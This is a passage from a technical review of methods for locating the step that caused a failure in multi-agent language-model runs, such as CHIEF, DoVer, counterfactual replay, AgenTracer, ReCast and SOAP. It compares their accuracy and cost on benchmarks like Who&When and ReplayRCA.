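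Other researchers leave the model unchanged and organise the log it reads. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CHIEF, which works in three stages.

First, a language model divides the run into subtasks, guided by two worked solutions to similar questions. Within each subtask, it lists each agent's observations, thoughts, actions and results, and links steps to the earlier results they used. These lists and links form the causal graph.

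Next, the model writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, which describes what success would have looked like: the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. Starting from the end of the run, it looks for subtasks that didn't meet their criteria, then for suspect agents within them, and finally for suspect steps.

The last stage separates causes from consequences. If a step received good input and produced a bad result, the method attributes the failure to that step. Otherwise it follows the links back to where the information first went wrong. When agents are stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the orchestrator if the orchestrator keeps repeating the same instruction despite errors, or to the other agent if that agent keeps failing even though the orchestrator keeps changing its approach. It also drops errors that the agents later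 corrected. In the paper, this stage is called counterfactual, but the model only infers what would have happened, without re-running the system.

In the museum trace, the oracle for the first subtask should require a visitor figure for 2023. The searcher's figure of 500,000 fails that test, but the orchestrator had asked for the "latest" figure, so the method attributes the failure to the orchestrator at step 1 instead. If the oracle also left out the year, the method would miss the error.

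Using DeepSeek-V3.2 and the correct answers to the tasks, CHIEF found the failing step in 52.0 per cent of short logs and 29.3 per cent of long ones. Without the answers, its accuracy fell to 45.6 per cent on short logs and stayed the same on long ones. It used about 20,000 tokens for a short log and 55,000 for a long one, roughly three times as many as reading the log once.

The three stages seem to depend on each other. On long logs, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5.2 to 19.0 per cent but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0 to 37.9 per cent. On short logs, step accuracy was 34.1 per cent with the graph and oracles together, and adding the last stage raised it to 52.0 per cent.

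CHIEF did much worse when Luo and colleagues re-ran it alongside other methods. The ranges below cover two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on all 184 logs with the right answers provided.

| Method | Steps, short logs | Steps, long logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 13–24% | 3% | 8,000 |
| Step by step | 33–36% | 19–21% | 32,000–111,000 |
| Binary search | 5–37% | 10–12% | 15,000 |
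| A2P | 45–50% | 21% | 8,000 |
| CHIEF | 37–41% | 10–14% | 69,000–73,000 |
| *DCFA* | 40–44% | 21–31% | 107,000–141,000 |
| CoLFA | 52–55% | 28–29% | 7,000 |

CHIEF still easily outperformed the original whole-log prompt, but the single A2P prompt outperformed CHIEF at about an eighth of the cost. Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method and had to adapt the others to a common set-up, which may have hurt CHIEF. Even so, CHIEF isn't yet a safe choice for developers, because its advantage disappeared when another team implemented it with a different model.

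#### Starting with a list of suspects

In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues use a simpler method called SDBL. The judge gets the whole log and a short list of steps to examine closely. One way to make the list is to check the log step by step without stopping at the first objection. Another is to use two rules, which flag repeated instructions and agents that exceed their authority, such as a FileSurfer that ends the run. All the tests below used GPT-4o without giving it the right answers.

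| List of suspects | Steps, short logs | Steps, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole log at once) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Random steps | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| Step by step | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Two rules | 33.3% | 27.8% |

On short logs, the random list produced all but 1.6 points of the improvement, so choosing the steps carefully made little difference. A random list of three steps from a nine-step log includes the failing step only about a third of the time, so the list may have helped mainly by showing GPT-4o how the steps were numbered. This again suggests that GPT-4o had been miscounting them.

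On long logs, the choice of suspects did affect accuracy, and both rules helped. Without the rule about authority, accuracy fell from 27.8 to 18.5 per cent. Without the rule about repeated instructions, it fell to 13.0 per cent, slightly below the accuracy with a random list. Using both rules took only about 25,000 tokens per log, compared with 111,000 for making the list step by step, but the rules suit systems like Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator gives orders and agents have clear limits.

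#### Following information through the run

DeFA, the method from Deng and colleagues, also builds a graph but splits long logs into segments. The model reads one segment in full and summaries of the others. It records which steps used which earlier information, flags suspicious steps, and traces what led to them and what they affected. A final judge then compares the flagged steps.

In one run, the WebSurfer retrieved a table of top films at step 12. At step 16, the Assistant compared it with another ranking and missed *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the team answered five instead of the correct answer, six. The links from step 12 to 16 to 19 showed the judge that the information was correct when it reached the Assistant, so DeFA identified step 16 as the failing step, as the annotators had.

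DeFA found the failing step in 49 to 53 per cent of the 184 logs, depending on the model, while the best of seven competing methods found it in 39 to 44 per cent. DeFA made almost nine model calls per log. Its accuracy was 17.2 per cent on logs of 33 to 130 steps, so its overall accuracy comes mostly from the shorter ones.

An ablation gives fairly good evidence that the links themselves help. When the final judge got the same suspects and text without the links between them, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on Who&When, where links alone added 1.6 points on short logs and 3.5 points, or two runs, on long ones. Their method, BLADE, gained a little more by also checking whether the receiving agent had used the information faithfully. In the museum trace, a link from the searcher to the analyst shows only that the analyst used the 500,000.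 The check would show that the analyst used a figure labelled 2024 to answer a question about 2023.

Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses to improve a spreadsheet agent's instructions. The agent then solved a share of test tasks 6 to 15 percentage points higher than it did with instructions based on another system's failure analysis. Each comparison used only 100 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

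CoLFA instead reduces how much the model reads. Ordinary code starts from the final answer and selects earlier steps linked to it by a handover or by a distinctive number, identifier or quotation. The model then reads those steps in detail, with a brief overview of the rest, and names the failing step in a single call. It can't name a step that the code didn't select. On LongRCA Bench, without being given the right answers, CoLFA found 22 to 24 per cent of failing steps using about 22,000 tokens per log, less than half as many as reading the whole log took.

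## Can re-running the system show which step was responsible?

Calling step 1 the decisive error in the museum trace implies that the team would have succeeded if the orchestrator had asked for the 2023 figure. Counterfactual replay tests that claim, whereas a judge that only reads the log does not. Replay restores the run to the point just before a step, changes the step and lets the agents continue.

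### The procedure and its control

A careful replay works as follows:

1. Restore the agents' contexts, tools and files to the moment before step $t$.
2. Replace the action at step $t$ with a correction.
3. Let the same agents continue on their own, and check the final answer.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agents' output varies.
5. Do it all again with the original action at step $t$ instead of the correction.

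The last part, the control, is needed because a second attempt can succeed even if nobody corrects anything. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and ran each task three more times, with the model's temperature at zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The agents failed in 85 of the 162 attempts, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Presumably a task that failed can also succeed by chance when repeated, so a failed run that succeeds after a correction may only have needed another try.

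Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the gain from a correction as the difference between two success rates. If $c$ of $k$ continuations succeed with the correction, and $o$ of $k$ succeed in the control, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{c - o}{k}.$$

With invented results, the museum trace might look like this:

| Step | Correction | Successes with correction | Successes in control | Gain |
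|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks for the 2023 figure | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points |
| 4 | The verifier rejects the figure because it is for 2024 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100 points |
| 5 | The orchestrator submits €4 million | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100 points |

The year disappears at step 1, but correcting the verifier helps more than correcting the request. Even with a corrected request, the searcher can still return the latest figure, and no agent will check the year. But if the verifier explicitly rejects the figure, every agent sees which year is needed. The step where a correction helps most is therefore not necessarily the step where the failure began.

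The last row shows a different problem. Writing the right answer into the final step would make nearly any failed run succeed, whatever caused the failure, so the gain doesn't show which step was responsible. A useful test has to limit what the correction can contain.

Five continuations are also very few for a single run. If the correction at step 1 made no difference, a gap as large as 4 against 1, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five. Small numbers of continuations work better for averaging results over many failures.

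### DoVer: turning a diagnosis into an edit

Ma and colleagues released DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", in December 2025. It divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason. DoVer then turns this hypothesis into an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction for another agent. In the museum trace, the edit might be "Find the number of visitors in 2023". DoVer tests each edit three times by restoring the saved state, inserting the edited message and letting the team continue.

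The first stage uses an improved version of the whole-log prompt. While developing it, Ma and colleagues tested the effect of numbering the steps, which the studies of log reading had not done. With the original prompt, GPT-4o often gave a step number beyond the end of the log. Numbering the steps raised its step accuracy from 6 to 21 per cent on Who&When's Magentic-One logs and from 15 to 40 per cent on its shorter logs. Miscounting seems to explain much of the original prompt's low score.

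Published logs usually don't contain enough to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step. They tested DoVer on Magentic-One and on a team built with AG2 that solves school mathematics problems.

| Tasks | Edits tested | Continuations that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (Magentic-One) | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
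| GAIA tasks from Who&When (Magentic-One) | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other easy GAIA tasks (Magentic-One) | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus mathematics (AG2) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It is partly confirmed if the agents follow the edited message and get clearly further without succeeding, and refuted if they follow it and get no further. All other hypotheses are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited message. On Magentic-One, DoVer confirmed 49 of 234 hypotheses, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive, although the paper's conclusion says that DoVer settles most hypotheses.

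A refutation can be informative. In one run, GPT-4o blamed the WebSurfer for not finding a data file that the WebSurfer had already opened. The edit told the WebSurfer to open the file, it did so, and the team still failed. But a refutation rules out only the correction that was tried, because a better-worded instruction at the same step might have worked.

Some inconclusive results pointed to faults in the system's design. In one case, the WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page, as the edit required, and scrolled down one screen instead. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

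#### How many of the repairs were second chances?

Ma and colleagues report no control that replays the original step. They compare DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try again, neither of which solved any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. That comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have recovered if restarted at the same point without an edit.

Huang and colleagues ran that control on seven set-ups, one of which used a mathematics team and problems of the same kind as DoVer's. In that set-up, replaying the original step rescued 42.1 per cent of failed runs, and correcting the step had no clear further benefit. Much of DoVer's 49 per cent could therefore come from giving runs a second chance rather than from the corrections, although the two studies didn't use the same runs. But in four of the seven set-ups, corrections rescued substantially more runs than plain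 replay did.

The choice of step also seems to matter on web tasks. Luan and colleagues compared intervening at different points with restarting from scratch for 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice based on the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

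The suspicious-step method clearly did more than give the team another try. But unlike the random-step method, it both chose the step and gave advice about the symptom, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from finding the right step.

A repaired run can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one task, the team had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. It never found the weather records, but on one complete rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, and acknowledged relying on general historical patterns. An evaluation function that checks only the answer counts this as a success.

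### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

If a model writes a bad correction for the step that caused the failure, the re-run may still fail, making that step appear not to be responsible. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, can work without a correction. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which earlier variables and chance determine each later one. The agent's state $s_k$ determines the probabilities of its possible actions, written $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The action leads to a tool result $o_k$, which becomes part of the next state, and this repeats until the outcome $y$.

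An intervention changes one variable at a chosen step of a run, keeps everything before it, and runs the rest again. A developer can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The simplest intervention samples the action again from the same model with the same input. If resampling often turns failure into success, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onwards.

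As mentioned earlier, redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose that step 1 of a three-step run has no effect on the result, step 2 goes wrong 40 per cent of the time and ruins the run when it does, and step 3 is harmless. In a run that failed, redrawing each step gives:

| Step redrawn | Steps that change | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 60% |
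| 3 | 3 | 0% |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2 only because redrawing step 1 also reruns step 2. Shah's rule of choosing the latest step with a statistically clear effect correctly picks step 2. ReplayRCA instead uses a control that keeps the original step 1 and reruns the later steps. The team also succeeds 60 per cent of the time in this control, so changing step 1 yields no gain.

A weakness of Shah's rule is that its answer can depend on how many continuations the developer runs. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the museum trace, redrawing the final submission rescues the run 8 per cent of the time. The developer would see one or two successes in 20 continuations, too few to count as a clear effect. With 500 continuations there would be about 40, and the rule would then attribute the failure to the orchestrator at step 5.

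Shah tested the rule only on a small synthetic run with a planted cause, where it found the pivotal step. Its performance on real agents, with long contexts and many interacting errors, is unknown.

A developer may instead want to know how a step affected the run through the agents' reasoning alone. *EDGE* (2026) corrects an error, keeps every tool result from the original run, and checks whether a later error disappears. This isolates one way the first error could have caused the second, but it prevents corrections from working by finding new information. In the museum trace, the searcher would send a corrected query and get back the old search results, which might not include 2023. *EDGE* would then understate how much the orchestrator's omission mattered.

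Not every method described as counterfactual re-runs the system. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes the later steps where it can and otherwise uses a model to predict the outcome. Such a prediction may be useful, but it is closer to reading the log than to running an experiment.

### Thirteen models try to repair 62 failures

ReplayRCA, released in October 2026, uses replay to score models that diagnose failures. A single agent does office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries or handling a product recall. A program checks the resulting refunds, cancellations, stock changes and e-mails exactly, without a judge or human labels.

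Canale and Soulis wanted to exclude failures that were just bad luck. They kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restarted each remaining run five times from just before its first irreversible action, with that action unchanged, and dropped the run if the agent succeeded more than once. This left 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps each.

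Each of 13 frontier models was told that the run had failed, read all of it, and chose one step and a replacement action for that step. The program removed or shortened free text in the replacement so the model couldn't pass the answer or a new plan to the agent. The original agent then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times without it.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with repairs that succeeded 51.3 percentage points more often than the control (95 per cent interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points. The order in between is uncertain, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Haiku's score rose to 47.4 points, which would have put it fourth.

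The control made a large difference even on these carefully selected failures. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time. Without a control, a diagnosis that changed nothing could have been credited with that success rate.

Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A likely reason is that these runs contained several independent mistakes, which one replacement action can't fix. On the 13 failures whose final result was wrong in three or more ways, the average gain was only 13 points. These runs resemble the museum example with both a wrong year and a wrong ticket price.

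In a late-delivery task, the agent's only recorded violation was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer. The models' diagnoses led to very different results.

| Change | Models | Successes with change | Successes in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the e-mail at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

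Step 42, in the last row, would count as correct under a lenient measure of step accuracy because it is right next to the step that most models chose, but the proposed change there made the results worse. The control at step 42 succeeded three times, probably because the agent got to write the e-mail again.

Canale and Soulis state that a successful repair doesn't identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Either repair gets full credit if it works. Either is also enough for an operator who wants the task done, but a developer who wants to stop the agent from skipping the policy would still need to know about step 5.

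The benchmark also has only one agent, so it provides little direct evidence about teams, where someone may have to decide whether the orchestrator should have passed on the year or the analyst should have asked for it. The shop is deterministic, so a program can restore it exactly by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result matches. Teams that browse the live web are much harder to restore.

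### Is the restored state really the same?

Replay can show what would have happened in the original run only if the restored state matches the original one. A developer can restore the state by loading a saved snapshot, or by restarting the system and feeding it the recorded replies until it reaches the chosen step.

Luan and colleagues' program checks that each request to a model or tool matches the record before returning the recorded reply, and stops if one doesn't. Replaying the record this way reproduced the original failure in 80.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 68.0 per cent for complete reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the program replayed two or three events and 26 points when it replayed nine or more. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use similar recordings to test new code against an old failure, taking some replies from the record and the rest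 from live execution. They tried this on six failures with simulated model calls.

A restored snapshot can look identical to the saved one and still behave differently from the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones exactly, and five restored copies of each state always behaved the same as each other. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

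Programs usually take random numbers in order from a long fixed sequence, and the snapshot had not saved the position in that sequence. The restored copies all restarted at the same place, while the live run had already moved on, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the live run.

Researchers should compare a restored run with the live one, since comparing restored copies with each other would have missed the problem. If the correction and the control start from the same restored state, comparing them is still fair, but the result may describe a slightly different run from the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report a measured rate of agreement with the live run, and note that DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and several other methods don't report one. How much the difference between restored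 and live runs affects attribution is unknown. Their test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final grade was the same in every case.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in 71 failed runs on AppWorld's simulated apps. Re-executing the recorded code reproduced 42 runs in full, and resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. When only the databases and test results were compared, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 with it.

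In one run, though, two replays passed every check but held different login tokens. When Liu and Lu had both log out and try to use an earlier token, one could still edit a playlist, while the app refused the other. This shows how a good correction could fail in replay for an unrelated reason, but not how common such cases are, because Liu and Lu constructed the continuation to expose the difference.

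Models hosted on another company's servers add variation that a developer can't remove. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical calls to a hosted model, made with the same random seed, and the two replies differed in every pair. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave the same reply when repeated. A developer using hosted models can't expect to reproduce a run exactly and has to compare success rates over many continuations.

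### Cost and actions that nobody can undo

Testing every step is expensive. A continuation from step $t$ of an $n$-step run has to generate about $n-t$ further steps. With $k$ continuations for each correction and $k$ for its control, the total is

$$2k\sum_{t=1}^{n}(n-t) = k\,n(n-1).$$

With $k=5$, that is 100 steps for the five-step museum trace and 12,250 for a 50-step run. Developers would usually let a judge suggest a few suspect steps and replay only those, but then replay can't find a cause that the judge overlooked. Even with one suspect per diagnosis, the ReplayRCA study used 6,258 continuations and about 960 million tokens, including development and a second experiment on live supervision.

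Some actions also have effects outside the system. If the museum's team had e-mailed its revenue figure to a funder, restoring the agents to step 1 wouldn't unsend the message, and ten continuations could send ten more. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible effect such as a payment or a deletion. A developer can avoid repeating these actions by replacing the real tools with simulated ones, if the simulation behaves enough like the real service.

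Recorded replies don't cover new requests that a corrected agent may make. The museum's log contains the result of a search for the latest visitor figure, but a corrected orchestrator would ask for the 2023 figure. The searcher would then have to use the live web, which may have changed since the failure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists changing outside services, hidden state and irreversible operations among the limits on how precisely replay can compare two runs. Luan and colleagues found that an outside service had changed its response when Wikipedia, which had answered a request in the original run, refused one during replay with a "too many requests" error.

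## Do models trained to trace failures do better?

Replaying every suspect step of every failure takes a lot of computation. *AgenTracer*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does this once for a few thousand runs and uses the results to train a small model. The model learns to predict, from the log alone, the step at which a correction would have made the run succeed.

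### How AgenTracer learns

The researchers work in four stages:

1. They run six multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and Smolagents, on coding, mathematics and general questions.
2. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1, which has the right answer, proposes a small correction to a step, and the system continues from there. The earliest step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.
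3. For each successful run, DeepSeek-R1 corrupts a step. If the run now fails, that step becomes the label.
4. They train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to name the labelled agent and step.

The resulting dataset has 2,476 labelled runs, a little over half of them on coding tasks. The researchers kept 266 for testing.

Training is by reinforcement learning, so the model never sees an example of a good diagnosis. It writes eight answers for each run, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. For a predicted agent $\hat\imath$ and step $\hat t$, the reward is

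$$R = F\left[\tfrac12\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat t - t^*)^2}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[\hat\imath = i^*]\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise. If the museum trace has the label "orchestrator, step 1", four possible answers earn these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator, step 1 | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator, step 5 | 0.50 |
| Searcher, step 2 | 0.30 |
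| Analyst, step 3 | 0.07 |

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can find exact steps, but it also rewards the model for blaming the searcher, only because the searcher acted next.

### Weaknesses in the labels

The algorithm in *AgenTracer* corrects the steps of a failed run in order, continues the run once after each correction, and labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the error. It has no control, so it can mislabel an earlier step because the second attempt happened to succeed. If the team succeeds 10 per cent of the time after a useless correction and the real error is at step 6, the chance that an earlier step gets the label is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent.

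The published prompt doesn't match this algorithm, though. It has DeepSeek-R1 read the whole run and name one mistaken step. If the researchers used the prompt as published, replay could confirm that correcting the chosen step works, but not that every earlier correction would have failed.

Injected errors have a different weakness, because the label is reliable only if everything before the error stays the same. Suppose researchers take a correct museum run and make the analyst use a ticket price of €12. If they regenerate the whole run, the searcher may return the 2024 figure this time. The run fails and the researchers label the analyst as the cause, although the searcher's figure alone would have made the answer wrong.

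AgenTracer's definition rules this out, because it re-simulates only the steps after the change. But the injection prompt produces a written instruction for altering a step, and the paper doesn't explain how the system kept the earlier messages fixed while following that instruction. Its data tables also don't separate injected failures from natural ones, so it is hard to tell how many labels the objection applies to. Who&When Pro's exact replay avoids the problem, and *Aegis* reduces it by starting from deterministic runs, in which it either alters an agent's input or replaces its output.

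### AgenTracer against the models of 2025

These are the scores on Who&When for methods that did not have the right answers. All the comparison models date from 2025.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
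| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |

AgenTracer-8B easily beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also named the right agent more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but the two were nearly equal at finding the right step. AgenTracer-8B found the step in one more of the 58 long logs and about two fewer of the 126 short ones. When both models were given the right answers to the tasks, it led by 3.4 points on long logs and 2.2 on short ones. The abstract reports an advantage of up to 18.18 per cent over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but no difference in the results table is that large.

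Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but the model may have learned to count steps as much as to diagnose failures. GPT-4o scored about the same once Ma and colleagues numbered the steps for it. Methods that don't train a model for the task have since done better. *FALAT* (2026), which prompts a general model to search the dependencies between steps, found 46.0 per cent of failing steps in short logs and 29.1 per cent in long ones.

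The researchers also gave AgenTracer-8B's written reasoning back to three systems, MetaGPT, MaAS and OWL Workforce, for three more rounds of attempts. Performance rose by between 4.8 per cent (OWL Workforce on GAIA) and 14.2 per cent (MaAS on mathematics problems). Feedback from GPT-4.1 using CRITIC, an older method, lowered MaAS's accuracy on GAIA by 5.5 per cent by the third round. This is good evidence that AgenTracer-8B's feedback was better than CRITIC's, but weaker evidence that finding the right step caused the gains, because there was no control in which the systems tried again without feedback.

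### Scoring steps instead of writing a diagnosis

Three methods from 2026 are much lighter. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers, and a small program uses those numbers to score every step. The step with the highest score is the prediction. These methods don't produce explanations, so they can't supply the kind of feedback that AgenTracer does, but they give a developer a ranked list of steps to check.

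#### StepFinder

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, treat a run as a sequence. An embedding model encodes each step's text and the name of its agent. A small network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, and an attention layer compares distant steps, with extra weight on those by similar agents. The final score for step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\ell_t + \beta\Delta_t - \gamma\,\frac{t-1}{T-1},$$

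where $\ell_t$ is the network's own score and $\Delta_t$ measures how abruptly the run changes at that step. The last term favours early steps, since later oddities are often consequences of an earlier mistake. Removing it cost about 3 points of accuracy.

The prefix problem is most extreme in this training data. A language model wrote 4,168 failed runs based on real failures, each with a new chain of events and a new faulty step. No agents carried out these runs, so nobody knows whether correcting the labelled step would have led to success.

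StepFinder still found 29.6 per cent of failing steps in Who&When's short logs and 23.0 per cent in its long ones. GPT-4o's best results on the same logs were 20.1 per cent on the short ones and 12.1 per cent on the long ones, the latter when it was asked for its three most likely steps. However, Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each set of logs and report different scores depending on which measure they optimised, so they may have chosen the settings by looking at the test results.

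StepFinder scored lower in later tests. Jin and colleagues, a team that includes several of its creators, retrained it on real runs and got 22.9 and 19.0 per cent. Another team kept the original training data but changed the encoder, and got 15.9 and 13.3 per cent.

#### ReCast

Jin and colleagues propose ReCast, a method that uses the hidden states of a frozen language model, Qwen3.5-27B. They first measured how similar the failing step's hidden state was to those of other steps and found it hard to tell apart from them, so ReCast learns a new representation.

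The method takes hidden states from eight of the model's 64 layers, chosen for how well they separate labelled failing steps from the rest. It describes each step by its pattern of activity and by its difference from the average step in successful runs. A small network then processes the whole run. During training, the network learns to give two slightly altered copies of each failing step similar representations, to move the representations of other steps further from them, and to rank the failing step first.

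Jin and colleagues trained ReCast for Who&When and TraceElephant on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each labeled the step that failed in the failed runs. At least two of the models agreed in 1,112 runs, and people settled the other 384.

Judges may agree on a step without having found the cause of the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tested labels from four frontier judges by restarting coding agents around the labelled step. For 66 per cent of the labels, the agents' chance of success did not drop at that step. A tracer trained on such labels may only learn to predict a judge's answer.

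ReCast found 45.4 per cent of the human-labelled steps in Who&When's short logs and 33.3 per cent in its long ones. On TraceElephant, it found 35.7 per cent for Captain-Agent and 27.0 per cent for Magentic-One. ReCast outscored every prompted judge in the comparison, even though the judges had the correct answers to the tasks. But the comparison leaves out the three models that labelled the training data, and their combined vote might score as well as ReCast or better.

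The advantage is far larger on Who&When Pro, where ReCast, trained on 5,006 of the benchmark's own runs, found 91.4 per cent of injected errors in 1,251 others. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time, found 63.6 per cent. A version of ReCast with a backbone of only 0.8 billion parameters found 87.9 per cent. A model that small is unlikely to interpret the runs better than GPT-5.6 Luna, so ReCast may have learned what injected errors tend to look like.

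#### SOAP

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, try to avoid step labels altogether. Their method, SOAP, needs only a collection of runs that failed. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main directions of variation in the hidden states mostly describe ordinary behaviour. If $V_c$ are the selected directions, $C$ is the set of them and $v_t$ is the hidden state for step $t$, the base score is

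$$S_t = \frac{1}{q_t+\epsilon}, \qquad q_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\langle v_t, V_c\rangle^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual directions poorly gets a high score.

The strangest step is often a late consequence of the error, such as a string of failed retries. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps each later step relies on, and passes part of the later step's score back:

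$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the weighted average score of the later steps that rely on step $i$. Suppose the museum's final submission scores 0.8 and the orchestrator's first request scores 0.5. If the steps that rely on the request average 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the request's score rises to 0.92. The submission stays at 0.8 because nothing follows it.

SOAP, using the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, found 47.6 per cent of failing steps in short logs and 34.5 per cent in long ones. Passing scores back raised accuracy by 8.5 points on short logs but only 1.1 on long ones.

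SOAP does rely on some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used about 25 labelled short logs and 12 long ones to choose its settings. This tuning seems to matter a great deal. When they replaced the directions learned from failed runs with random ones and tuned again, SOAP still scored 33.3 per cent on short logs and 25.3 per cent on long ones, well above the 12.1 and 5.1 per cent expected from guessing. A simple classifier trained on the same 25 labelled runs scored 43.9 per cent on short logs, but only 20.7 per cent on long ones.

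### Better, or just cheaper?

The table compares each tracer's step accuracy with the best prompted result on the same Who&When logs. The tracers did not have access to the correct answers.

| Tracer | Short logs | Long logs | Best prompted result | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% | GPT-4o, best prompt for each set (with the answer at least on short logs) | 20.1% | 12.1% |
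| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | CHIEF using DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the answer | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | GPT-5, best of six methods | 49.2% | 25.3% |

Comparing rows is risky because the methods weren't all tested in the same way. SOAP's scores are averages over three random test sets of 63 short and 29 long logs, while StepFinder's cover all 184 logs. ReCast leaves out two short logs and considers only steps written by a model, which excludes tool outputs. AgenTracer-8B isn't publicly available, so Jin and colleagues had to copy its published scores instead of running it on their version of the test.

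None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Zheng and colleagues report that directly prompted models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra found 43 to 52 per cent of failing steps in short logs and 25 to 39 per cent in long ones. Their test sets were about the same size as SOAP's but probably contained different logs. On that evidence, the tracers no longer have a clear advantage in accuracy on natural failures. SOAP and ReCast may still be ahead of most prompted models on long logs, but in a test set of 29 logs, a single log changes accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

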